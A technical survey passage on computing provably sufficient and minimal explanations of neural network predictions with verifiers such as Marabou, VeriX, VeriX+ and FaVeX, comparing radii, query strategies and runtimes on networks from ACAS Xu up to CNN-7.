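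The restriction turns each query of the deletion algorithm into a local robustness check, which verifiers could already handle. A network is locally robust if every input within distance ε of the given one gets the same class, and an input within that distance that gets a different class is an adversarial example. Each query searches for an adversarial example that leaves the features in S unchanged. The verifier only needs different input ranges. A fixed feature gets a range of width zero, and a free feature gets the range from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, cut off at the ends of its domain.

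Huang and Marques-Silva require the verifier to accept fixed features, report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. The deletion algorithm can then explain any model that the verifier supports, including models that are not neural networks. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, concludes that computing an explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features.

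The restricted version has become so common that *FAME* (2026), which presents a newer explainer, treats "abductive explanation" and "distance-restricted explanation" as synonyms. Two papers that both report abductive explanations may therefore have proved quite different results.

### The three-feature network at three radii

The radius changes the explanation as well as its cost. The network from the first section predicts class 1 if ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) exceeds 0.5, and the input is (1, 1, 1). Within a radius ε, the worst that a free feature can do is drop to 1 − ε. The lowest outputs of the ReLU are then:

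| ε | 2 and 3 free | 1 and 2 free, or 1 and 3 | All free | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | the empty set |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | {1}, {2} and {3} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {1} and {2, 3} |

At a radius of 0.3, no allowed change alters the prediction, so no feature needs to be fixed. At 0.7, the prediction changes only if all three features drop together, so fixing any one of them prevents the change. At 1, each feature can cover its whole domain, so the explanations are the same as with no limit. The explanations change at two radii, 0.625 and about 0.83, and stay the same in between.

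A set that is sufficient at one radius is also sufficient at every smaller one, so the minimum explanation never shrinks as ε grows. But the explanation that the deletion algorithm returns can shrink. At a larger radius, the algorithm may have to keep a feature early in the traversal order fixed, and this may let it free several later ones.

### Why a small radius makes queries easier

A verifier has to split on ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, and a small radius ε leaves fewer of them. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives the value z on the given input. If the features in a set F are free, this value can move by at most ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over F, where wᵢ are the neuron's weights. If |z| is larger than this bound, the sign is fixed and the verifier can treat the ReLU as linear. For example, a neuron connected to 784 pixels with weights of average size 0.05 can move by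 up to 39 if every pixel ranges over [0, 1], but by less than 2 if ε is 0.05. Narrower ranges in the first layer also narrow the ranges in later layers.

In the three-feature network with all features free, the ReLU's input lies between 3 − 4ε and 3. It stays positive for every ε below 0.75, so the verifier never has to split at ε = 0.3 or ε = 0.7.

A small radius also tightens the bounds on ReLUs that remain undecided. In the earlier example with two identical neurons, the true margin was 0.25, but the linear bounds only guaranteed −0.25 when x ranged from −1 to 1. If x ranges from −r to r, the same bounds guarantee 0.25 − r/2. This is positive for any r below 0.5, so the verifier can complete the proof without a split.

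Limiting how far the input may change does not improve the worst case. If we multiply a network's first-layer weights by 10 and adjust the biases to keep the same values on the given input, a change of 0.1 has the same effect that a change of 1 had before. How small the radius must be to help therefore depends on the network.

### Three hundred ReLUs, but five features

Huang and Marques-Silva tested the approach on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, five classes and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The verifier was Marabou, an SMT-based tool built for neural networks, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query on a two-core machine. They picked three random inputs for each network and explained each of them at two radii, measured on normalised features. Their 135 runs per radius add up as follows:

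| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per explanation | 27 s | 494 s |
| Longest time | 17,220 s | 16,505 s |
| Runs with a timeout, so only a sufficient set | 6 | 29 |
| Empty explanations | 63 | 30 |
| Non-empty explanations, proven minimal | 66 | 76 |

A few of the published entries cannot be right. For one input, the explanation is empty at 0.1 but has two features at 0.05. Four runs with a timeout are also listed as taking less than 4,800 seconds in total. These errors are too few to change the overall pattern.

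Doubling the radius made the median run 18 times slower and caused almost five times as many runs to time out. But runs with a smaller radius were not always faster. One input took 1,111 seconds at a radius of 0.05 and only 46 at 0.1. At 0.05, Marabou had to prove that four features could vary together, whereas at 0.1 four of the five features stayed fixed, which left much less to search. Huang and Marques-Silva attribute long runtimes to both the radius and the number of freed features, and consider the radius more important.

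Restricting how far the input may change reportedly raised the limit from a few tens of ReLUs to several hundred, an improvement of more than an order of magnitude. This is correct for the number of ReLUs, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five features and about 13,000 parameters, compared with 784 features and 15,700 parameters for the digit networks of 2019. At a radius of 0.1, the median run took about 100 seconds per query, and at that rate 784 queries would take more than 21 hours.

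The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the radius, because the solver changed at the same time and Huang and Marques-Silva did not run Marabou without a radius. The difference between the results at radius 0.05 and 0.1 is better evidence that the radius matters, since everything else stayed the same.

### VeriX: from five features to a thousand pixels

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the same approach to images. It also runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou, limiting each query to 300 seconds. Its main addition is a traversal order based on sensitivity. VeriX changes each pixel's value, runs the network once, and records how much the score of the predicted class falls. It then tries to free the pixels in order, starting with those that matter least. Pixels tried early are the most likely to be freed, so this order tends to leave only the important ones in the explanation.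 To measure sensitivity, VeriX sets each pixel to zero for traffic signs but inverts it for MNIST digits, where most of the background is already zero.

On MNIST, the sensitivity order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order, but took 175 seconds instead of 157. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it reduced the size less, from 384 pixels to 357, and increased the time from 814 seconds to 854. The order is a heuristic, so although no pixel can be removed from these explanations, smaller ones may exist.

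The third dataset, TaxiNet, consists of pictures from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft, reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. The network estimates the distance to the taxiway centreline. Because the output is a number, the guarantee is that the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The explanations mostly marked the lines on the taxiway, but some also included an empty area at the bottom of the picture, where a centreline could have appeared.

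Wu and colleagues timed VeriX on several networks. A dash means that they gave no average size:

| Network | Pixels | ReLUs | ε | Time (s) | Size | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 20 | 5% | 175 | 181 | minimal |
| Digits, fully connected | 784 | 60 | 3% | 616 | – | minimal |
| Taxiing, fully connected | 1,458 | 60 | 3% | 387 | – | minimal |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1,024 | 60 | 3% | 1,830 | – | minimal |
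| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 20 listed | 0.5% | 854 | 357 | minimal |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 20 listed | 3% | 12,935 | – | minimal |
| Digits, large convolutional | 784 | 50,960 | 3% | 1,841 | – | sufficient |
| Traffic signs, large convolutional | 1,024 | 106,416 | 3% | 8,770 | – | sufficient |

Calling the explanations "minimal" assumes that no query timed out. Wu and colleagues don't report the number of timeouts, but they write that single checks usually finished within a few seconds. A classifier needs more checks than a regression network because VeriX has to rule out every other class. This is why the taxiing network took less time than the digit network of the same size, although its images have almost twice as many pixels.

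The networks with minimal explanations are smaller than they appear, if Wu and colleagues list their layers accurately. They list a ReLU after each convolution in the large convolutional networks, but no activation function after the convolutions in the small ones. The small networks would then contain only 20 ReLUs. A convolution without an activation function is linear and can be merged with the next layer, so each small network would be equivalent to one with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. That is no larger than the networks of 2019, although it now distinguishes ten kinds of traffic sign in colour. If the convolutions did have ReLUs, each small network would contain thousands of them.

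For the two large networks, VeriX replaced Marabou's complete search with DeepPoly, which only propagates linear bounds. The digit network has about 312,000 parameters, and each of its explanations took half an hour. The resulting pixel sets are sufficient but not proven minimal, and without their average sizes we can't tell how much of the image they leave free to change.

Wu and colleagues measured how incomplete verification affected the size of the pixel sets on their small networks. On MNIST at a radius of 5%, DeepPoly gave sets of 331 pixels, compared with 181 for the complete search. On traffic signs at 0.5%, it gave 385 compared with 357, in almost the same time. They attribute the smaller gap on traffic signs to the smaller radius, at which bound propagation often settles the query and leaves little for the complete search to do.

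### What a guarantee inside a small ball covers

For an image with 256 brightness levels, a radius of 5% allows a free pixel to change by up to 12 levels, and a radius of 0.5% by one level. The VeriX guarantee for traffic signs at 0.5% therefore covers only changes too small to see.

An explanation over the whole domain is a rule that also applies to other inputs. In the three-feature network, {1} at ε = 1 means that any input with x₁ = 1 gets class 1. At ε = 0.7, {3} is also an explanation, but it isn't a general rule about the network, because the input (0, 0, 1) has the same value for feature 3 and gets class 0. That input lies outside the ball, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee.

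A comparison by Wu and colleagues mixes up these two kinds of guarantee. They tested each Anchors explanation by pasting it onto other images from the same dataset 1,000 times. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations. The same table lists VeriX at 100%, but that score refers to changes within ε. Replacing the background with another image changes the input far more, and Wu and colleagues did not report how VeriX explanations perform in that test.

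They also suggest that the 5% radius on the taxiing images protects the estimate against modest changes in brightness, such as those caused by weather. The proof does not cover this, because it keeps every pixel in the explanation at its exact value, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too.

If the explanation is empty, the network is robust in the whole ball, including to small changes in brightness, but the user learns nothing about which features matter. On the ACAS Xu networks, almost half of the runs at radius 0.05 gave an empty explanation.

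### The choice of radius

The main objection to distance-restricted explanations is that they depend on ε, which someone has to choose. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a classifier with one feature, learned from five data points, that switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.695. For the input 0, the explanation is empty at ε = 0.5 but contains the feature at ε = 0.7.

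On trained image networks, changing the radius can have a large effect even when both radii are tiny. Bassan and colleagues explained MNIST predictions at several radii. At 0.007, the explanations averaged 59 pixels and took 53 seconds. At 0.012, they averaged 219 pixels and took 110 seconds. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these radii are about two and three levels of brightness out of 256. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which studies networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, reports the opposite problem on two credit datasets. At a radius of 0.01, too few inputs had a non-trivial explanation to compute proper averages.

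Wu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable radius is not trivial. For one image of a 0, all pixels were free at a radius of 1%, while very few were free at large radii. They propose computing explanations at many radii and colouring each pixel by the largest radius at which it is still free. The result shows the shape of the 0 and gives the user more information than a single explanation, but the runtime is multiplied by the number of radii. Huang and Marques-Silva say the choice of radius ε depends on the application and should reflect how much robustness the user wants or how many inputs the explanation should cover.

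Some applications have a natural radius, such as the known error of a sensor. Images usually don't, and the same radius can be a mild restriction for one network and a severe one for another. A radius that makes the runtimes acceptable may be far too small for the user's question.

### Unrealistic inputs

Wu and colleagues defend the radius by arguing that explanations over the whole domain have to hold for every possible input, which they call "not necessary or realistic". Almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. If one such image changes the prediction, the explanation has to include pixels that rule it out, even though no user will ever submit it. This may partly explain why the 2019 explanations of MNIST digits contained about 500 pixels.

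The argument is a sound criticism of using the whole domain. A small ball has the advantage that a verifier can search it, but it is a crude replacement for the set of realistic inputs. It excludes a digit in someone else's handwriting and includes faint noise that no scanner would produce.

Another solution is to specify which inputs can occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Suppose that in the three-feature network x₁ is never smaller than x₂. Fixing feature 2 at 1 then forces feature 1 to be 1, so {2} is sufficient over the whole domain. Without the constraint, the explanation would be {2, 3}, but feature 3 is needed only to exclude inputs that can't occur.

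Constraints of this kind are practical for tabular data, where an analyst can specify, for example, that a person's years of work can't exceed their age. For images, no one has a formula that separates photographs from noise. Izza and Marques-Silva say that learning the distribution of realistic inputs from data doesn't solve the problem either. The learned distribution may be wrong, it makes unusual inputs unlikely without ruling them out, and they know of no clear way to build it into an automated reasoner.

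## How much time do fewer and cheaper solver queries save?

Since 2022, researchers have cut the time needed to produce a proven explanation by between a third and nine tenths. Where they compared networks of different sizes, the saving was about the same on each, so runtimes still grew as quickly with network size as before. Fixing the state of neurons in advance does address the exponential growth, but it produces a different kind of explanation.

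In the VeriX paper, Wu and colleagues give the time needed to compute an explanation as d · P(f), where d is the number of features and P(f) is the time for one query on the network f. A larger image increases d, while a larger network increases P(f), exponentially in the worst case. Making fewer queries therefore helps with large inputs but doesn't reduce the effect of network size.

### Testing many pixels with one query

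VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, replaces one-by-one deletion with a form of binary search (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The search splits the features into two halves, keeping them in traversal order, and uses the verifier to check whether the whole first half can vary. If the verifier proves that it can, that single query frees the whole half, and the search moves on to the second. If the verifier can't prove this for a half, the search splits that half again, down to single features if necessary. With a complete verifier and no timeouts, the search finds the same explanation as one-by-one deletion in the same order.

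On the three-feature network with free features ranging over their whole domain, the search can save or waste queries depending on the feature order. In the order 3, 2, 1, it first frees features 3 and 2 together, which succeeds, and then tests feature 1, which fails. That takes two queries instead of three. In the order 1, 2, 3, it first tries features 1 and 2 together and gets a counterexample. It then frees feature 1, tries feature 2 again, and tries feature 3. That takes four queries, and the third repeats the first.

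For an image with 1,024 pixels, the algorithm needs the following numbers of queries:

| Pixels that have to stay fixed | One at a time | Binary search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 2 |
| The last one in the order | 1,024 | 20 |
| The last 256 in the order | 1,024 | 387 |
| Every fourth one in the order | 1,024 | 1,279 |
| All | 1,024 | 1,535 |

The third and fourth rows both describe explanations of 256 pixels. Binary search is much faster in the third because the irrelevant pixels come first and the verifier can free them in large batches. If the pixels that have to stay fixed are spread evenly, almost every batch contains one of them and fails. Even with a perfect order, binary search stops helping once about two thirds of the pixels have to stay fixed.

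A good traversal order therefore saves time and makes explanations smaller. VeriX ranked pixels by setting each one to zero or inverting it, although the explanation only has to hold for changes within ε. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time vary within ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score, using interval bounds or CROWN. Pixels with the highest lower bounds come first because they are the least likely to matter. VeriX+ computes all these bounds in parallel.

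If an explainer tests pixels one at a time, the order has little effect on the runtime. On MNIST at a radius of 0.01, Bassan and colleagues got explanations of 153 pixels in 90 seconds when they ordered the pixels by sensitivity, and 231 pixels in 98 seconds when they used the image's stored order.

### How far the number of queries can fall

However it searches, an explainer needs k different counterexamples to prove that an explanation with k features is minimal, plus at least one proof that the explanation is sufficient. The counterexample for feature i must differ from the input in that feature and match it on the rest of the explanation, so it can't show that any other feature is necessary.

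The VeriX explanations of MNIST digits had 181 pixels on average, and an explanation of that size takes at least 182 queries. The deletion algorithm takes 784, so the number of queries can fall by a factor of at most 4.3. For the traffic sign explanations, which had 357 of 1,024 pixels, the maximum reduction is a factor of 2.9.

Wu and colleagues report that VeriX+ reduced the time on MNIST by 90%, a factor of ten. If the explanations were about as large as before, fewer queries can't account for the whole reduction. Part of the rest probably comes from the fact that most of the queries the search skips would have ended in proofs, which tend to take longer to find than counterexamples.

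VeriX+ also makes failed queries faster. For a classifier with ten classes, a query consists of up to nine solver calls, one for each class that could overtake the predicted one. VeriX made these calls in no particular order. VeriX+ starts with the class that has the second-highest score on the original input, because a small change is most likely to produce that class. If this call finds a counterexample, the other eight are unnecessary, but a proof still requires all nine.

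A hard query that frees a batch of 512 pixels at once may reach its time limit without an answer, and the search then has to split the batch and start again. De Palma and Urban's explainer FaVeX addresses this by switching between batches, binary search and single features.

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 and that Huang and Marques-Silva had already adapted to explanations. Like the binary search, QuickXplain divides the features into groups. It tracks which features it has kept, freed or not yet decided. Unlike the binary search, it can change the order in which it tries to free them, so it may arrive at a different explanation. According to Wu and colleagues, QuickXplain's explanations tend to be smaller than those from binary search but take longer to compute. On traffic signs, VeriX+ reduced the size of explanations by 38%.

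### Counterexamples in advance and queries in parallel

Bassan and Katz had proposed a binary search two years earlier, in *Towards Formal XAI* (2022). They were concerned that queries slow down as the algorithm frees more features, because the verifier has to search a larger space. They therefore added a second search, which looks for contrastive explanations with only one or two features.

If changing a single feature can alter the prediction, that feature belongs to every explanation, and the deletion algorithm can keep it without a query. If changing a pair of features can alter the prediction, the two can't both be free, so once the algorithm frees one, it can keep the other without a query. In the three-feature network, {1, 3} is such a pair. If the algorithm tests the features in the order 3, 2, 1, it frees features 3 and 2 with one query each and then keeps feature 1 without a third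 query.

The queries for pairs are small because only two features vary, but there can be many of them. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and testing them all at a tenth of a second each would take more than eight hours. The second search therefore saves time only if it finds useful pairs early.

The pairs also limit how much larger an explanation can be than a minimum one. By the duality between the two kinds of explanation, if no two of 40 contrastive explanations share a feature, every sufficient set has at least 40 features. An explanation with 60 features is then at most 1.5 times as large as a minimum one. This guarantee is weaker than the hitting-set algorithm's, but the explainer doesn't have to rule out every smaller set to get it.

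Another approach, which Izza, Huang and colleagues developed in *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024), is to run several queries at the same time. In deletion, each query depends on which features the algorithm has already freed, but a counterexample remains valid when more features become free. An explainer can therefore test many features in parallel, adding each one separately to the same free set, and keep in the explanation every feature for which it gets a counterexample. It can't combine proofs in the same way, because features 2 and 3 might each be able to vary alone but not together.

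Suppose the explainer has freed feature 1 in the three-feature network. It can then test features 2 and 3 at the same time. Both tests return counterexamples, so {2, 3} is the explanation, and the last two steps of deletion have become one. Parallel testing like this helps most when many features have to stay fixed, which is when binary search does worst.

Running queries in parallel on p processors can speed up computing an explanation by at most a factor of p, and it may increase the total computation. If a verifier can't decide a query on a large network, running other queries at the same time won't enable it to do so.

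### Proving the explanation on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduced the computation each query needs by running it on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly on the inputs covered by the query. For example, many sigmoid neurons output values close to 1 for all of these inputs. Their method removes such neurons and adds to the next layer an interval containing every value they could have contributed. If a neuron's output lies between 0.98 and 1 and its outgoing weight is 2, the interval is [1.96, 2].

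The smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score for that class. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, the proof also holds for the original network. If the ranges overlap, the features may still be sufficient, because the merging may have made the ranges too wide.

The toy network from the first section shows both cases. With features 2 and 3 fixed, its scores were [15, 22] for class 1 and [46, 55] for class 2. Bassan and colleagues merge its three hidden neurons into one, using a simplified rule for the illustration, and get [12, 28] and [31, 59]. These ranges are wider but still don't overlap, so the proof succeeds. When they also free feature 2, the ranges become [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap. They then undo part of the merging, leaving only the first two neurons merged. The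 ranges shrink to [8, 22] and [37, 55], which no longer overlap, and this proves that feature 3 alone is sufficient.

The full algorithm does this for each feature:

1. It builds a network with 10% of the original neurons and asks the verifier whether the feature can be free.
2. If the verifier finds a proof, the feature stays free.
3. Otherwise, the algorithm takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the original one. If the original also changes its prediction, the feature has to stay fixed.
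4. If the original does not change its prediction, the algorithm restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again, up to the full network.

After the first feature, the algorithm starts at the network size that last worked.

Bassan and colleagues tested this with the verifier CORA on three networks. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons each and about 400,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, has two convolutional and two dense hidden layers with ReLUs. Its listed layers add up to about 4.2 million parameters, but their sizes are slightly inconsistent, because 64 square channels can't produce exactly 32,768 inputs to the first dense layer. The traffic sign network has two convolutional layers and one dense hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, with about 600,000 parameters. The paper doesn't specify the hardware.

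| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Radius ε | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time on the original network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Saving | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Time limit per explanation | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size at the limit, original network | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Size at the limit, with merging | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

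The last two rows give the average number of pixels left when each method had to stop. These sets of pixels are sufficient but not proven minimal. The pixel counts show the practical benefit of merging more clearly than the runtimes do. After 100 seconds on MNIST, merging had halved the number of pixels that had to stay fixed. The appendix gives 101.7 for traffic signs instead of 230.6, probably a copying error, because 101.7 is also the standard deviation listed for the other method.

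Bassan and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the same minimal explanation as deletion if nothing times out. The proof assumes that the verifier decides every query on the full network. CORA's bounds on the possible outputs are usually not exact for sigmoid networks, so it is safer to treat the resulting sets as sufficient but not proven minimal.

The radius for CIFAR-10 is also extremely small. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the guarantee covers no other image that such a file could store.

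### Why merging saves only about half

Merging makes each query faster, but not dramatically. On MNIST, an average query took 0.08 seconds on a network with 10% of the neurons and 0.25 seconds on one with 90%. On traffic signs, it took 1.89 and 15.68 seconds. CORA's runtime therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, or more slowly, so there was no exponential growth for merging to avoid. Failed attempts on small networks also take time, which offsets part of the savings.

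Moving between reduced network sizes works better than always using the same one. At the 100-second limit on MNIST, moving between sizes left 204 pixels fixed, compared with 286 for the best single size, 50% of the neurons. Networks with 10% of the neurons left 507 fixed because many proofs failed, while networks with 90% left 373 because each query took so long.

The benefit of merging also depends on the activation function. On CIFAR-10, with the same time limit of 1,000 seconds, merging reduced the size of the sets by 31% for a ReLU network and 46% for a sigmoid one. Neurons that level off near a constant value are easier to replace with a narrow interval. For a text classifier with few nonlinear neurons, merging only reduced the time from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

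To see how the saving changes with network size, Bassan and colleagues ran the method on three networks of increasing size, all trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Original (s) | With merging (s) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 472 | 335 | 29% |
| Medium | 1,045 | 781 | 25% |
| Large | 1,953 | 1,383 | 29% |

Runtime increased by a factor of 4.1 from the small to the large network, both with and without merging, so merging saved the same share of the time on both. The traffic sign network showed a larger saving, but it also had a different activation function and dataset. Three networks are a small sample, but these results don't support the paper's expectation that the benefit becomes much larger in bigger models.

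The speed-up is much larger in the comparison with VeriX on pictures from the taxiing aircraft. Bassan and colleagues needed 36 seconds for an explanation, compared with 8,815 seconds in the VeriX paper. But they used a different verifier and did not time it on the original network, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to merging. Their main experiments have a proper baseline, but it tests features one at a time, so the results don't show how much merging would speed up a binary search.

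### Why little carries over from one query to the next

The hundreds of queries for one explanation all concern the same network and input, yet most verifiers start each from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends the verifier Marabou to reuse some of the work. During branch and bound, a verifier often proves that certain ReLU states can't occur together in a counterexample, for example that neuron 3 can't be active while neuron 7 is inactive. The extended Marabou stores these combinations, called conflicts, and in later queries a SAT solver checks each branch against them. The solver can then discard the branch or infer the states of more ReLUs without new calculations.

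Plain deletion can't reuse conflicts in this way, because a conflict is only valid in a later query if that query allows no inputs beyond those of the earlier one. Each time the algorithm succeeds in freeing a feature, it tries to free another as well, so the next query covers a larger set of inputs and the old conflicts may no longer hold. If it fails to free feature 5 and moves on to feature 6, neither query covers all the inputs of the other.

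When a batch fails, binary search tests smaller parts of it with queries that cover fewer inputs. A failed query often ends quickly with a counterexample, before the verifier has learned many conflicts. A query that times out can leave more conflicts behind because the verifier has searched for longer.

Elsaleh and colleagues ran the method on 1,000 traffic sign images, with free features ranging over their whole domain. Only 70 images produced any conflicts that a later query could use. On these 70, the average explanation found within the time budget shrank from 848.52 to 844.21 features, or by 0.5%. The verifier stored 92 conflicts per image, but they affected the search only about twice. Storing them also took time, and the method was sometimes slightly behind during the first 20 seconds.

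The speed-ups the paper highlights come from other tasks. The method was 1.35 times as fast at finding the largest radius within which a prediction holds, and 1.92 times as fast at checking a spacecraft controller by dividing its input space. In both tasks, many later queries cover part of an earlier one. FaVeX also carries information from one query to the next, but it reuses search branches instead of conflicts.

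### How far general SMT solvers reach in 2026

The SMT solvers of 2019 failed on MNIST even when the network had only one small hidden layer. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) report SMT-based explanations for much deeper networks. They use OpenSMT, a general-purpose solver, and avoid the long series of queries.

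Their method gives the solver one formula, which states that the input has its given values and that the network predicts another class. These two conditions can't both hold, so the solver returns a proof of the contradiction. The program then extracts a Craig interpolant from this proof. The interpolant is a formula about the input features alone that is true of the given input and rules out every other class, so it describes a region of inputs that all get the same prediction.

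For example, the three-feature network predicts class 1 whenever 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.5, so this inequality is a valid explanation of this kind for the input (1, 1, 1). It covers every input with x₁ = 1 and every input with x₂ = x₃ = 1, so it includes both abductive explanations, {1} and {2, 3}. Unlike a set of features, it also shows that a higher value of one feature can offset a lower value of another. But it doesn't identify a minimal set of features, so its guarantee isn't directly comparable with those of VeriX or VeriX+.

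A single query is still hard if the solver has to consider both states of every ReLU. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this work in two ways. The first is to suggest that the solver start with the state each neuron has on the given input, which changes only the order of the search. The second is to fix neurons in that state, which removes the other case from the formula. To keep the result correct, the program adds the condition for that state to the explanation. For the neuron in the three-feature network, the condition is 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 1.

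The experiments used fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer and 100 inputs from each dataset. The image networks had 1 to 14 hidden layers, and the networks for two medical datasets had 1 to 8. The time limit per explanation was 15 minutes for traffic signs, 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5 for medical data. The server had a 64-thread processor and 256 GB of memory.

Without guiding or fixing, no run finished on networks with more than four hidden layers (200 ReLUs), even for the heart-attack data, which has only 13 features. That is ten times the number of ReLUs in the largest networks of 2019, but the 2019 explanations were proven minimal sets of features, so 200 is a generous estimate of how many ReLUs a general SMT solver can now handle when given a complete description of a network.

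Guiding the solver let it handle considerably larger networks while keeping the whole network in the formula. Fixing every neuron was the fastest approach on traffic signs and the medical data. The largest traffic sign network had 700 ReLUs, 3,072 inputs and about 189,000 parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, fixing every neuron led to timeouts in the deeper networks. A mixed approach usually came first or second. It looks for a nearby input with a different prediction and fixes only the neurons whose state is the same for both inputs.

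Fixing all neurons makes the network linear, which removes the main source of exponential growth in solving time. No other technique here changes how solving time should, in theory, grow with network size. In practice, the linear problems can still be too hard for the solver, as the timeouts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to OpenSMT's simplex procedure, which performed poorly on the heavily constrained formulas. With 200 neurons per layer instead of 50, more of the methods timed out.

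When neurons are fixed, the explanation only covers inputs on which those neurons keep their state. On the heart-attack networks with up to four layers, fixing all neurons still gave broader explanations, although this restriction would be expected to narrow them. Every explanation from the guided method lay inside the corresponding one from the method that fixed all neurons. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the simpler constraints are easier to generalise from. This comparison used an interpolation method that stays fairly close to the given input, so it doesn't show that fixing would always give broader explanations.

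Kolárik and colleagues also compared their method with VeriX, including a setting in which free features could range over their whole domain. VeriX was much slower on images, where it has to test hundreds or thousands of features, and slightly faster on the heart-attack data. They could not get VeriX+ to run on their deeper networks, so the comparison doesn't include its binary search. The formulas from OpenSMT are harder to read than the list of pixels VeriX returns, because they can take up megabytes and users need another program to turn them into a picture.

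## What is the largest network explained so far, and with what guarantee?

The largest network with published, proven explanations appears to be CNN-7, an image classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban explained six of its predictions with their tool FaVeX (ECOOP 2026). The resulting pixel sets are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are minimal. The largest image classifiers with well-documented minimal explanations have about 100 ReLUs.

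### How FaVeX saves time

FaVeX starts with the same binary search as VeriX+ but gives each batch query only a tenth of the normal time limit, so a hard batch takes little time before the search splits it. Once the verifier fails to free a feature tested on its own, FaVeX stops the binary search and tests all remaining features one at a time. It tests the features that are easiest to free first, so few long runs of free features remain after the first failure, and batch queries would help less.

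When the verifier splits a query into branches, FaVeX also stores the final branches and starts the next query from them. The conflicts that the extended Marabou learns can become invalid when the next query allows more inputs, but branches remain valid because each neuron is either active or inactive on any input. The verifier only has to recompute the bounds. Old branches can still slow it down if the splits are a poor fit for the new query, so FaVeX discards them when there are too many.

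The largest speedup comes from a faster search for counterexamples. Before it starts branch and bound, a verifier usually runs an attack that changes all the free features at once to try to change the prediction. If this fails, FaVeX runs another attack that starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction in the previous query and varies only the newly freed features. In the three-feature network, when only feature 1 is free, the input (0, 1, 1) comes closest, with an output of 1. When FaVeX frees feature 2 as well, it keeps feature 1 at 0, varies only feature 2, and finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1). On a real network, it runs 128 of these searches in parallel on a graphics processor.

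De Palma and colleagues measured how much time each technique saves, using the same verifier throughout. On a traffic sign network with 100 ReLUs, binary search alone took 477 seconds per explanation. Reusing branches reduced this to 275 seconds, restricting the search for counterexamples reduced it to 55 seconds, and switching to single features reduced it to 30 seconds.

The traversal order matters less. VeriX+ ranks pixels by a lower bound on the predicted class's score, while FaVeX uses a lower bound on that class's margin over the others. On a CIFAR-10 network with 100 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations of 204 pixels with the FaVeX order and 223 with the VeriX+ order. On CNN-7 with MNIST digits, the VeriX+ order gave smaller explanations, with 429 pixels instead of 457.

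### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX on two fully connected networks and two convolutional ones. The following averages are for standard explanations, in which the algorithm fixes every pixel that the verifier can't prove free:

| Network | ReLUs | Parameters | Dataset | ε | Images | Time (s) | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-10x2 | 20 | 31,000 | MNIST | 0.1 | 100 | 21 | 71 |
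| | | | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 100 | 26 | 352 |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | 157,000 | MNIST | 0.2 | 100 | 48 | 83 |
| | | | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 287 |
| | | | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 100 | 14 | 204 |
| CNN-3 | 24,600 | 218,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 10 | 2,690 | 248 |
| | | | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 8,984 | 461 |
| CNN-7 | 230,000 | 17.2 million | MNIST | 0.25 | 3 | 14,318 | 452 |
| | | | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 3 | 25,487 | 731 |

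The network sizes are for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The convolutional networks have about a quarter fewer ReLUs when used on MNIST, because its images are smaller.

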